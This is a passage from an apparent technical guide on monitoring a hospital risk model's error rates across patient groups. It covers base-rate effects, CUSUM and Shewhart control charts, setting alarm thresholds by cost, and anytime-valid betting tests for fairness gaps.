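The gap in false positive rates between B and A grows from 11 points to 20 in the last column, although each probability is as accurate as before. So each measure in the table shifts under some kind of change in the base rate. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two patterns as differences between groups. If ill patients look alike in both groups, and healthy patients do too, a model that ignores group membership has equal error rates. If instead people with the same recorded characteristics face the same risk in both groups, the best possible model is calibrated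 in each group, but its error rates generally differ.

The distinction matters when labels are late. Under their assumption, Asiaee and Aryan can use the formula for the share flagged to estimate the new base rate from flags alone. A share of 35% in B gives (0.35 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 25%, which is correct. But if the real cause is an influx of high-risk patients, the share is 43% and the same formula gives a base rate of 39% instead of the true 25%. The method also assumes that the error rates have not changed, so it cannot check whether the model still works.

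### Does an error-rate gap show a worse model?

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that gaps in error rates reflect how risk is distributed in each group more than the quality of the decisions. If the hospital knew every patient's true risk and flagged everyone above the same cut-off, all patients would face the same standard. But if more of B's patients had risks above the cut-off, more of them would be flagged and stay healthy, and B's false positive rate would usually be higher. A double standard would show in how the model treats patients close to the cut-off, but the false positive rate averages over everyone who stays healthy, including patients far from it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

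A later version of the paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), gives a medical example based on about 15,000 US adults. Diabetes is slightly more common among Asian Americans (11%) than White Americans (9%). If doctors screen everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5%, the false positive rate is 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for White Americans. This rule treats equal risks equally, yet a two-point difference in base rates comes with a 12-point gap in false positive rates, enough to breach a 10-point tolerance. Doctors could screen 75% of each group by using cut-offs of 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients, but they would then fail to screen some Asian patients at relatively high risk and would screen some White patients who had little to gain.

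The false positive rate can fall even when the model gets worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of rearrest for a violent offence in the Broward data, then made the estimates for Black defendants less precise by averaging the scores of low-risk and high-risk people. This lowered the group's false positive rate, but it matched the rate for white defendants only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than chance. At the hospital, a model that gave everyone in B a risk of 20% would be perfectly calibrated. With a cut-off of 25%, it would have a false positive rate of zero in B but miss every ill patient in the group.

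A change in who arrives at the hospital can also lower B's false positive rate. Suppose a new screening campaign brings in 80 more healthy people from B each month, all at such low risk that the model flags none of them. The rate falls from 20% to 10%, although the model still flags the same 16 people in error. Such an influx could hide a real deterioration in the model's performance on the patients B had before.

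Pfohl and colleagues similarly show that even the best possible model, fitted to unlimited and representative data, will generally perform differently across groups if the groups differ in their characteristics or risks. Equal performance is therefore an unreliable sign of fairness, and a performance gap alone does not show that a better model is possible.

This objection has limits, because how widely risk estimates spread around a group's average depends on how informative the recorded data are for that group. If the hospital has long medical histories for A but only short ones for B, the model will separate ill from healthy patients less well in B. A gap in true positive rates would then reflect the distribution of estimated risk, as Corbett-Davies and Goel argue, but the hospital could reduce it by collecting better data. A calibration check would not reveal this weakness. Corbett-Davies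 and Goel themselves give the example of a bank that rates loan applicants only by neighbourhood. Its scores can be calibrated for every racial group even though it turns away creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas.

The objection also depends on the labels being right. Police do not arrest everyone who commits an offence, and they may arrest members of one group more readily, so a difference in recorded base rates can be partly an artefact of policing. The same problem arises with an illness that doctors miss more often in B.

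### Who bears the errors

Even if a gap has an innocent statistical cause, the people in the disadvantaged group still bear the errors. ProPublica argued in its reply to Northpointe that a score that seems accurate and unbiased to judges looks very different to defendants whom it wrongly classifies as future criminals. Kleinberg and colleagues add that people in the higher-scoring group who don't have the outcome have done nothing to warrant their higher scores.

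Chouldechova turns the argument into a formula. Suppose a court gives defendants with a high score the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is

(longest − shortest) × (FPR of one group − FPR of the other)

If a high score added a year to a sentence, the 22-point gap in the COMPAS data would mean that Black defendants who would not reoffend served about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not. Equal predictive values would not reduce this difference. The formula applies where a flag brings a penalty, but some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, and there a high score may be a benefit.

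Both arguments are valid. A healthy person in B is 2.25 times as likely to undergo unnecessary tests as one in A, whether or not the model could be improved. But the gap does not show that the model has deteriorated, so it is a poor reason to retrain the model or to shift B's cut-off automatically. In the Broward example, Corbett-Davies and Goel assumed that a single cut-off of 25% was best for everyone. Equalising false positive rates would instead require two cut-offs, 17% and 31%, with the lower, stricter one for white defendants. A hospital worried about the burden on B might do more good with a cheaper or less invasive follow-up test. It should report the gap regularly, but raise an alarm only for changes that need investigation.

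### Choosing the measure

Since some gaps are unavoidable, the hospital needs one primary measure for its alarm. Roy and colleagues propose choosing it by how each kind of error affects the patient. For a model that predicts readmission after discharge, a missed case sends a vulnerable patient home without support, while a false positive mostly wastes a nurse's time, so they prioritize the missed-case rate. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they choose the missed-case rate at a fixed rate of flags. Fixing the flag rate matters because a model can always miss fewer cases by flagging more people, and nurses who receive too many flags begin to ignore them.

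The choice is less clear for a model that predicts death in hospital, because both kinds of error can harm the patient. A missed case can delay intensive care, and a false positive may lead doctors to raise end-of-life decisions too early or to give more invasive treatment than the patient needs.

For the hospital in the example, a missed illness is worse than an unneeded test, so the true positive rate is the natural choice. Another advantage is that the current model's expected gap on this measure is zero. However, the monthly estimate for B is less precise, because it uses only B's 20 true cases, while the false positive rate uses 80 people. Staff should still see the other measures, because together they help to explain an alarm. If B's true positive rate falls while its false positive rate stays at 20%, the model has become worse at recognising illness in B. If both rates fall, the patients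 may have changed, or someone may have raised the cut-off.

A hospital that uses the probabilities themselves can instead monitor calibration within groups and AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration within groups is compatible with equal AUROC, so both measures can have a null hypothesis of no gap without making an alarm inevitable. They also detect different faults. Halving every predicted risk in B would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, found that leading models for detecting skin cancer often overestimated the risk in new datasets, which AUROC alone would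 not have revealed. However, Corbett-Davies and Goel note that AUROC also depends on the spread of risk in each group, so some gap in AUROC may be normal even when the model is calibrated within groups.

### Choosing what to compare it with

For a measure with an unavoidable gap, the simplest remedy is to compare each group with its own baseline. B's false positive rate would start at 20%, and only a departure from 20% would count. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) instead used a fixed tolerance of 0.1. It ran a CUSUM, a chart that accumulates evidence of deterioration, on 21 combinations of model and dataset. Nine of them set off an alarm within two steps of deployment, because an adjustment meant to reduce the gap had never brought it below 0.1. Another five set off an alarm only after the researchers simulated a shift. The nine early alarms correctly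 showed that the gap exceeded the tolerance, but not whether it had changed.

A baseline has two drawbacks. It includes whatever disparity existed on the first day, so someone has to judge that disparity separately before launch. It is also an estimate, so it adds noise to the comparison. B's false positive rate in one month has a standard error of 4.5 points. If the baseline also comes from a single month, the difference between that month's rate and the baseline has a standard error of 6.3 points. A baseline from a full year would add little noise.

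The hospital can also calculate the expected gap from Chouldechova's equation. It sets target values for the true positive rate and the predictive value, say 80% and 50%, and inserts B's current base rate. At a base rate of 20%, the expected false positive rate is 20%, and at 25% it is 26.7%. The alarm then responds to departures from the expected figure. The targets must come from outside the data being tested, because the equation holds for any set of counts. If the hospital inserted the month's observed values for all three terms, it would get back the observed false positive rate, and the alarm could never sound.

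This method needs a good estimate of the base rate. With one month's data, the 95% interval for B's base rate runs from about 12% to 28%, which puts the expected false positive rate between 11% and 31%. A year's data narrows the range for the expected false positive rate to between 17% and 23%. If doctors underdiagnose the illness in B, the expected rate will be wrong however many patients there are.

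The equation is perhaps more useful before launch, to check whether a set of tolerances is achievable. Suppose the hospital wanted all three measures in B to be within 5 points of those in A. B's false positive rate would be lowest at the limits of the other two tolerances, a true positive rate of 75% and a predictive value of 55%, where it would be 15.3%. That is 6.4 points above A's, so no model could meet all three tolerances while A's results stay as they are. If the three measures share a single tolerance, it has to be at least about 6 points for any model to meet it.

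### Adjusting for the mix of patients

A gap may also arise because a larger share of one group's patients are hard to classify. Suppose the model detects 90% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones in both groups. If two thirds of A's ill patients are severe cases but only one third of B's are, the true positive rate is 80% in A and 70% in B. Reweighting A's cases to B's mix gives A a rate of ⅓ × 90% + ⅔ × 60% = 70%, the same as B's.

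Pfohl and colleagues recommend a general form of this calculation alongside the ordinary comparison. They reweight the whole population to resemble the subgroup on a chosen characteristic, then compare the model's performance in the two. In US census data, differences in recorded characteristics explained much of the performance gap between racial and ethnic groups for a model that predicted income. Those differences generally did not explain much of the gap for a model that predicted enrolment in public health insurance, and knowing a person's group also improved that model's predictions for nearly all groups. Risk-adjusted control charts apply a similar correction patient by patient.

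Adjustment can also conceal a fault. Pfohl and colleagues warn that it does not distinguish between cases that are inherently hard and those the model handles badly because its developers had too few examples. In the hospital, the adjusted gap is zero, but the model still misses 30% of B's ill patients and 20% of A's. If the developers could improve its results for mild illness, B would benefit most, but an alarm based only on the adjusted gap would not prompt them to try. Adjustment is also hard in a small group, because B's 20 true cases a month would split into about 7 severe and 13 mild. For both reasons, it is safer to base the alarm on the unadjusted true positive rate and use the adjusted rate to investigate the cause.

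## Control charts and the price of a false alarm

The hospital knows that group B's true positive rate should normally be 80%. It will check that rate for as long as the model is in use, and every check is another chance of a false alarm. Factories had the same problem when they began to sample goods from the production line. Their solution, the control chart, later spread to hospitals.

### How false alarms add up

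Suppose the hospital runs an ordinary test at the 5% level every month, each time on that month's cases alone. As with the 10-point alarm earlier, the chance of at least one false alarm while nothing changes grows with the number of tests, *n*:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

A hospital that switched from monthly to weekly tests to protect patients better would raise its chance of at least one false alarm in the first year from 46% to 93%.

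This formula assumes that the looks are independent. If the hospital retests all the data gathered so far, successive tests share most of their cases and the chance of a false alarm rises more slowly, to about 19% after ten looks and 32% after fifty. With enough looks, a false alarm still becomes certain.

The hospital could keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5% by running each monthly test at the 0.43% level. But the gap between A and B in a single month would then have to reach about 28 points, instead of 19, to set off the alarm. Separate tests also don't combine evidence across months, so three bad months in a row raise no alarm if none is bad enough alone.

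Heart surgeons ran into the problem of repeated tests in the 1990s. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* (Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns, 1998) proposed testing after every operation, at the 1% level, whether the death rate in the most recent series of patients differed from the rate in all earlier ones. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) argued that the method had no meaningful false-alarm rate without a correction for repeated tests. It also pointed out that new operations were continually added to the baseline, so a slow deterioration could go unnoticed.

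### Shewhart charts

The engineer Walter Shewhart devised the oldest control chart in the 1920s. It plots each new result between fixed limits, usually three standard errors on either side of the normal value. For B's monthly true positive rate, the lower limit is 80 − 3 × 8.9, or about 53%, so the alarm goes off if the model misses at least ten of the 20 ill patients. If the true missed-case rate stays at 20%, a false alarm occurs about once in 32 years. But if the rate rises to 30%, the chart takes 21 months on average to detect the change.

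If the hospital tightens the limit to seven missed cases, the chart will detect the rise in about two and a half months, but it will also give a false alarm roughly once a year.

Feng and colleagues, whose 2022 guide adapts these methods to clinical AI, describe the limits as a way to separate two kinds of variation. Common-cause variation is the predictable error that any model makes, while special-cause variation comes from an unexpected change, such as new treatment guidelines. They recommend Shewhart charts for isolated errors and other charts for changes that last. This is because a Shewhart chart uses only the most recent result. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, note that a Shewhart chart has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs, for a given false-alarm rate. But it loses much of the evidence about a small change that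 persists.

### From Wald's test to the CUSUM

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, does use all the earlier cases. It compares two hypotheses, for example that the model misses 20% of B's ill patients or that it misses 30%. Each case adds a score to a running total, equal to the logarithm of how much more likely that case is under the second hypothesis than the first:

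missed case: ln(0.30/0.20) = +0.405

caught case: ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.134

The test ends when the total crosses either of two boundaries. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, sets each boundary's distance from zero at the natural logarithm of one over the acceptable error rate. An upper boundary of ln(1/0.05) = 3.0 keeps the chance of wrongly concluding that the rate has risen below 5%. A lower boundary of −ln(1/0.20) = −1.6 keeps the chance of missing a rise below 20%. On average, the test needs about 55 cases if the rate is 20% and 75 if it is 30%. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates needs about 110.

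According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), researchers have retrospectively applied Wald's test to two British scandals: the deaths of children after heart surgery in Bristol, and deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered many of them.

The test suits a question that needs one answer, but a monitor has to keep running. If the hospital dropped the lower boundary and kept adding scores, a good record would delay the alarm when performance later got worse. After a normal year, B's total would be about −6.2. If the missed-case rate then rose to 30%, the total would take another 220 cases, or 11 months, just to climb back to zero.

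The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which Ewan Page introduced in 1954, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

S*ₜ* = max(0, S*ₜ*₋₁ + w*ₜ*)

Here w*ₜ* is the score for the latest case, and the alarm goes off when S reaches a boundary *h*. If the model misses a patient, catches the next and misses a third, S goes from 0 to 0.405, then 0.272, then 0.677. If it catches the next six, S returns to zero. In effect, a CUSUM is Wald's test with its lower boundary at zero, restarted each time S reaches that boundary. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011) argue that rare adverse events need this kind of cumulative monitoring instead of a routine annual check.

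Xie and colleagues used a CUSUM chart to detect a shift too small to see in a plot. They simulated a stream of noisy measurements whose average shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th. With a boundary of 2, the chart raised an alarm 60 measurements after the shift. A boundary of 1 would have detected the shift sooner, but it would have given a false alarm at the 112th measurement.

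### A boundary for group B

The hospital can use the two scores above to run a CUSUM on B's missed cases. The chart tests for a change from B's own baseline. If A's results stayed the same, a rise in B's miss rate from 20% to 30% would put B at the limit of the 10-point tolerance.

The usual way to describe a CUSUM's false alarms is the average run length, the expected time to a false alarm while nothing has changed. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a simple guarantee:

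average run length ≥ e*ʰ*

If the hospital accepts one false alarm a year on average, it needs a run length of at least 240 true cases. Setting e*ʰ* equal to 240 gives a boundary of ln 240 = 5.48.

While the missed-case rate is 20%, the score loses an average of 0.026 per case before any restart. After the rate rises to 30%, the score gains an average of 0.3 × 0.405 − 0.7 × 0.134, or about 0.028 per case. At that pace, it would climb from zero to 5.48 in roughly 195 cases, or nearly ten months. The true average is nearer 170 cases, because the floor at zero cancels some of the early losses. The model would therefore miss about 17 to 20 additional patients in B before the alarm.

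### Why the guarantee is too cautious

The guarantee holds, but the real run length with this boundary is about 11,000 true cases. The hospital asked for no more than one false alarm a year and would get about one every 45 years. As a result, the chart would take months longer than necessary to detect a real problem.

The gap arises because the guarantee is calculated as if each stretch between restarts lasted only one case and had a 1 in 240 chance of ending in a false alarm. These stretches actually last five cases on average, and only about 1 in 2,300 reaches the boundary. Most fall back to zero early. A score that does reach the boundary usually jumps past it, because each missed case adds 0.405 at once, and the simple formula leaves out the excess. *Beyond boundaries* describes Lorden's corrections for this overshoot.

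Simulation gives a better boundary. The hospital simulates thousands of long series of cases with a missed-case rate of 20% and records when the score in each first crosses a trial boundary. If the average number of cases before a crossing (the average run length) is higher than necessary, the hospital lowers the boundary and repeats the simulation. Steiner and colleagues avoid the random error in simulation by dividing the range of possible scores into about 250 steps and calculating the chance of moving from each step to every other. They then find the average run length by solving a set of linear equations.

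For group B, a standard approximation to that calculation gives a boundary of about 2.1. The average run length is then about 13 months, and the chart detects a rise to 30% after about 50 cases, or two and a half months. Steiner and colleagues' chart shows a similar discrepancy. Its boundary of 4.5 guarantees an average of at least 90 patients between false alarms, but they calculated that the average was about 9,600.

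Even with an average run length of a year, the chance of a false alarm within the first 12 months would be about 60%, because run lengths vary roughly as waiting times for random events do. A CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur but not the chance of ever having one, which anytime-valid tests can limit.

The run length also depends on the baseline. If the model has always missed 22% of B's ill patients and the hospital assumes 20%, the average run length at a boundary of 2.1 falls from 13 months to about 8. An error of this size is quite likely, because even a full year of B's data leaves a standard error of 2.6 points.

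The boundary also has to allow for group size. If the hospital used a boundary of 2.1 for group A, which has 90 true cases a month, it would get a false alarm about every three months. To get only one a year, it would need a boundary of about 3.25, and it would still detect a rise to 30% in a month. With the same number of false alarms per year in both groups, the hospital would therefore take more than twice as long to detect the rise in B as in A.

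### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

No chart can be best for every possible change, so theorists look for the one with the shortest delay in the worst case. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, formulated this as an optimal stopping problem. His criterion is the average delay when the change comes at the worst time, after the worst possible run of earlier results. For a CUSUM, that is when the score is zero. Lorden showed that, among all rules with at least a given average run length, the CUSUM's delay approaches the shortest possible as the required run length grows. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no rule does better on this criterion at any run length.

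Reducing false alarms makes the hospital slower to detect a real change. For long run lengths, the delay grows as ln(run length) divided by the average gain per case after the change. In group B, doubling the time between false alarms therefore adds about ln 2/0.028 = 25 cases, or five weeks, to the delay.

The CUSUM's memory of earlier results helps more when false alarms must be rarer. With one false alarm a year, it is barely faster than the Shewhart chart with a limit of seven missed cases. If the hospital wants only one every eight to ten years, a Shewhart chart with a limit of nine missed cases takes almost nine months to detect the rise, while a CUSUM with a boundary of 4 takes less than six.

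Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, consider Lorden's criterion too pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible history as well as the worst moment. They also discuss changes that come so late that a long series of false alarms precedes them, for which the best rule is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a relative of the CUSUM. Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the evidence for every possible date of the change, whereas a CUSUM uses only the date that best fits the data.

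Moustakides's proof, which his *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure in Continuous Time* extends to processes observed continuously, assumes independent cases and known rates before and after the change. In practice, the rate after a change rarely matches the one the hospital assumed. If B's missed-case rate rises only to 25%, the score gains almost nothing per case on average and reaches the boundary mainly through random fluctuation. Detection then takes about five months with a boundary of 2.1 and more than two years with 5.48. A hospital that cares about smaller changes should test 20% against 25% from the start, although this needs more cases.

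Outside medicine, Kruyt's master's thesis *Towards Fair ML* (2023) compared five methods for detecting discrimination by a deployed model. The three most effective in 13 artificial datasets with different biases were the CUSUM, a variant of Wald's test and a Bayesian method. Kruyt recommends combining methods instead of relying on one.

### Adjusting for each patient's risk

An ordinary CUSUM treats every case alike, so it can raise an alarm because the patients have changed. Steiner and colleagues' solution gives each patient a different score. Let *p* be a patient's estimated risk of dying after surgery, and suppose the chart should detect a doubling of the odds of death. The scores are

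death: ln[ 2/(1 − *p* + 2*p*) ]

survival: ln[ 1/(1 − *p* + 2*p*) ]

A death counts for less when the patient's risk was higher. The death of a patient with a 2.5% risk adds 0.67, and survival subtracts 0.02. For one of the higher-risk patients in the study, death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43.

They tried the method on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre, using the first two years to estimate the risks. Trainee surgeons' patients had a death rate of 2.5%, against 6.6% overall, and an unadjusted chart signalled that the trainees were doing unusually well. Another unadjusted chart raised an alarm about an experienced surgeon. Both signals disappeared after adjustment for risk, because the trainees had operated on easy cases and the experienced surgeon on hard ones. Without the adjustment, the hospital would have investigated two differences in skill that did not exist.

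The way a chart scores each patient also affects how quickly it detects a change. A simpler chart, which adds up observed minus expected deaths, took an average of 485 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death. Steiner and colleagues' chart took 215, with the same average run length before a false alarm. In simulations reported in *Debate*, Woodall and Steiner also found that the risk-adjusted CUSUM performed much better than the variable life-adjusted display, a chart that hospitals widely use to follow surgical results case by case.

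In group B, the hospital could adjust for how severe the illness is. With the earlier miss rates of 10% for severe cases and 40% for mild ones, the model would miss 20% of B's ill patients if two thirds of them were now severe cases. A rise in the overall rate from 20% to 30% multiplies the odds of a miss by 1.71. With 1.71 in place of 2 in the formula, a missed severe case adds 0.47 to the score and a missed mild one adds 0.29. If the share of severe cases fell to one third, the model would miss 30% of B's ill patients even though the model itself had not changed. The ordinary CUSUM would soon raise an alarm, while the adjusted score would keep drifting towards zero.

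Like the adjusted gap earlier, the adjusted chart is better for explaining an alarm than for raising one. Its risk estimates must come from somewhere other than the model. If the hospital used the model's own scores and the model began to underestimate illness in B, the model's misses would look normal. Steiner and colleagues similarly warn that surgeons could make their results look better by overstating how difficult their cases were.

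### Setting the boundary by cost

A conventional significance level doesn't account for the burden of a false alarm or the harm from a delay. Steiner and colleagues point out that average run lengths have no accepted standard like the 5% level, because what is tolerable depends on the application. The hospital can instead compare the burden of false alarms with the harm from delays directly.

Suppose a real rise to 30% happens in B once every five years. Each month of delay then means two more missed patients. The table expresses losses in missed cases and considers two kinds of investigation. Reading patient files counts as half a missed case, and taking the model out of use during a full inquiry counts as ten.

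| Boundary | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay | Yearly cost, file review | Yearly cost, full inquiry | Largest share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.1 years | 2.5 months | 1.5 | 10.1 | 18% |
| 3 | 3.4 years | 4.0 months | 1.8 | 4.6 | 40% |
| 4 | 10 years | 5.7 months | 2.3 | 3.3 | 67% |
| 5.48 | 47 years | 8.4 months | 3.3 | 3.6 | 90% |

In the first row, the delay causes about five more missed cases every five years, or one a year. The hospital also has 0.9 false alarms a year, which cost 0.45 if it reviews files and 9 if it holds a full inquiry.

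Of these four boundaries, 2.1 costs the least when an alarm leads to a file review, and 4 costs the least when it leads to a full inquiry. If each missed case did four times as much harm, the best boundary for a full inquiry would fall to 3. Towards the upper end of the table, doubling the cost of an investigation raises the best boundary by up to 0.7, and doubling either the harm per month or the frequency of real changes lowers it by the same amount.

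The figures for harm and frequency are guesses, but a fixed boundary also relies on unstated guesses about both. The costs also change less near the best boundary than far from it. A hospital that holds full inquiries loses little by choosing 5.48 instead of 4, but choosing 2.1 triples its costs.

*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) sets out a more formal version, which goes back to the mathematician Albert Shiryaev. It minimises the average delay plus a penalty for a false alarm, for an assumed frequency of changes. The best rule raises an alarm as soon as the probability that a change has happened passes a fixed level, and a larger penalty raises that level. If the hospital expected one change every five years, it would begin each update by allowing a 1 in 1,200 chance that the change came with the latest case. It would then multiply the odds of a change by 1.5 if the model missed the patient,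 or by 0.875 if the model caught them. Staff may find the resulting probability easier to interpret than a CUSUM score, though it depends on the assumed frequency.

### How many alarms are real

If B has one real change in five years and one false alarm a year, at most one alarm in six is real. The proportion is lower if staff find and fix some changes before the chart detects them. A medical test for a rare disease has a low positive predictive value for the same reason.

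False alarms from hospital bedside monitors can become so frequent that nurses respond more slowly or turn the monitors down, an effect known as alarm fatigue. It is uncertain how far this applies to model monitoring, since a bedside monitor may sound many times in a shift and a subgroup chart perhaps once a year. A rare alarm is also a problem if the people who receive it have never handled one before. In either case, it helps to tell reviewers in advance what share of alarms should be real, so that they don't take a false one as proof that the monitor is broken.

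A higher boundary increases the share of alarms that are real, as the last column of the table shows, but it also delays detection. It is often better to use a first response that takes little effort.

### Graded responses

One CUSUM can use both the loose and strict boundaries suggested earlier for B, say 2.1 for a warning that prompts one clinician to read patient files and 4 for a full review. If the clinician finds no fault, the score should keep running, because resetting it would discard evidence that counts toward the second boundary. The hospital should reset the score to zero only after it has corrected a fault or established that there was none.

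Warnings can also use data that arrive earlier than the final labels. Feng and colleagues suggest that the monitor of a model predicting 30-day survival could track how well it predicts survival at five days. They argue that such a substitute need not meet the strict standards of a drug trial, because a false alarm is much less serious. Where no early outcome exists, a chart can track the model's inputs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study that used a CUSUM to detect changes in audio recordings for diagnosing COVID-19. Like other proxies, such a chart justifies little more than a warning.

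The review should start with the explanations that are easiest to check. Feng and colleagues recommend that monitoring teams follow hospital announcements, since a new treatment policy or a change of equipment may explain the alarm. For harder cases, they suggest a cause-and-effect diagram that sorts possible causes into changes in how common the outcome is, in the patients' data, and in how the two are related. Steiner and colleagues advise that an independent assessor with clinical knowledge examine the deaths that triggered an alarm, because the cause may be a risk factor missing from the adjustment, or poor care before or after the operation.

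A high score alone does not justify suspending a model, because care without it may be worse. Feng and colleagues accept suspension as a response to a substantial loss of performance, and want regulators to be able to put a model's licence on hold if it deteriorates at several hospitals. But at a missed-case rate of 30%, the model still catches 14 of B's 20 ill patients a month. If doctors working without it would catch only ten, suspending it would harm the group the alarm is meant to protect.

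*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* raises the same concern about AI "judges", models that check the output of other medical AI systems. It proposes using CUSUM charts to track how often clinicians disagree with a judge, and holding a review in proportion to the risk whenever the score crosses the boundary. Some judges block unsafe output or direct urgent cases to staff, so disabling one may remove a safeguard. The paper therefore recommends checking the fallback before the system is deployed. For the hospital, that means measuring, while the model still works, how many of B's ill patients doctors find without it.

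## Tests that stay valid however often they are checked

A CUSUM that runs for long enough will raise a false alarm. An anytime-valid test keeps the chance of ever raising one below a set level, such as 5%, even if staff check it after every patient for as long as the model is in use. The test treats evidence as winnings in a game of chance and relies on an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939.

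### A gambler who bets against the model

Imagine a gambler who suspects that the model has become worse at recognising illness in group B. She starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis that the model misses no more than 20% of B's ill patients. She stakes all her wealth on each new ill patient. Each patient the model misses multiplies her wealth by 1.5, and each one it recognises as ill multiplies it by 0.875.

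If the model misses exactly 20%, the average multiplier is

0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1

so she cannot expect to gain. If it misses only 15%, the average is 0.97 and she can expect to lose. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, call a bet fair if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every possibility that the null hypothesis allows. Her bet is fair for any missed-case rate up to 20%, so the hospital needs only an upper limit for the normal rate.

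Now suppose that she quits as soon as her wealth reaches 20, and let *P* be the chance that this ever happens while the null hypothesis is true. Her average final wealth is then at least 20 × *P*. But no rule for when to quit can turn fair bets into an expected profit, so the average is also at most 1, and *P* is at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality. For any level α,

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

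The formula does not include the number of checks, so a hospital that accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm about B can set the boundary at 20 and check as often as it likes.

The gambler's wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. If the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time. For this guarantee to hold, she must fix each bet before she sees the result, and each bet must be fair given everything she has seen so far. The second condition may fail if cases depend on one another.

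In group B the real chance of a false alarm is about 4%, because the bettor's last win usually takes her wealth a little past 20. The test allows unlimited checking, but it still needs a correct baseline. If the model has always missed 22% of B's ill patients and the hospital sets the limit at 20%, each bet is slightly in her favour, and the chance of a false alarm rises to about 17%.

### How soon the alarm comes

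If the missed-case rate is 30% from the first day of monitoring, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows by an average of 0.028 per case, like the CUSUM score described earlier.

Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, show that the average time to reach a boundary is roughly the boundary's logarithm divided by this growth. For a boundary of 20, that is 3.0/0.028, or about 106 true cases, which take just over five months to collect.

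Individual runs vary widely around that average. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the gambler needs about 160 cases, whereas a test that is run only once needs about 110. Being able to check at any time requires the extra 50 cases.

A hospital that can plan its checks may do better with a group sequential test, which is common in drug trials. Researchers schedule the interim checks in advance and divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among them. According to *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), such a test can be more likely to detect a real effect than a betting test with a single fixed boundary, because its guarantee covers only the scheduled checks. It therefore suits an audit with a fixed timetable, but its guarantee doesn't cover an extra check prompted by a complaint.

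The multipliers 1.5 and 0.875 are the best ones for a rise to 30%. If the rate rises only to 25%, the gambler's wealth hardly grows, and the alarm could take ten years. With multipliers of 1.25 and 0.9375, which suit the smaller rise, it would take about 20 months. Because the hospital doesn't know how large a change to expect, it can bet half the initial wealth with each pair of multipliers and add the results. This mixture is still an e-process. It would detect a rise to 30% after at most about 130 cases instead of 106, and a rise to 25% in about two years.

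### Betting on a gap between groups

The bets so far compare B with a fixed rate. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, bet on the difference between two groups instead. To test equal opportunity, the auditor takes ill patients in pairs, one from each group. Let *Y*_A be 1 if the model flagged the patient from A and 0 if it did not, and define *Y*_B in the same way. Each pair multiplies the gambler's wealth by

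1 + λ(*Y*_A − *Y*_B)

where λ is the size of her bet. If λ is 0.4, she gains 40% when the model flags A's patient and misses B's, and loses 40% when it does the opposite. Nothing changes if the model treats both alike. When the two true positive rates are equal, the winning and losing pairs are equally likely, so the bet is fair whatever the rates are. The auditor needs no baseline. Pairs of healthy patients would test for equal false positive rates, and pairs of any patients would test for statistical parity.

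The gambler doesn't know in advance which group fares worse, or by how much, so she adjusts λ as she goes. Chugg and colleagues use a rule called Online Newton Step, which starts λ at zero and, after each pair, moves it towards the value that would have earned more. The steps shrink as results accumulate. The first pair whose members differ moves λ straight to its limit of ½ or −½. The limit keeps her from losing more than half her wealth on any one pair.

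Suppose the true positive rate at the hospital is 80% in A and 70% in B. Even a gambler who knew the best constant bet, a λ of about 0.26, would need about 225 pairs, or 11 months of B's cases. That is twice as long as comparing B with a fixed rate, because the results from A add noise. When one group supplies more cases, Chugg and colleagues average the results that have come in since the last bet. With four or five patients from A for each one from B, the gambler would need about 150 of B's cases, or less than eight months. The adaptive rule takes longer because it has to estimate the best bet from the data.

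They also prove a bound on the average number of pairs before the alarm. If the true gap is Δ, that number is at most a constant times

(1/Δ²) × log( 1/(Δ²α) )

Halving the gap therefore makes the bound more than four times as large. No test can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. The formula shows how the bound grows as the gap shrinks, but it isn't useful for planning. With the constants in the proof, the bound for a gap of 10 points is about 100,000 pairs, or more than 400 years of B's data.

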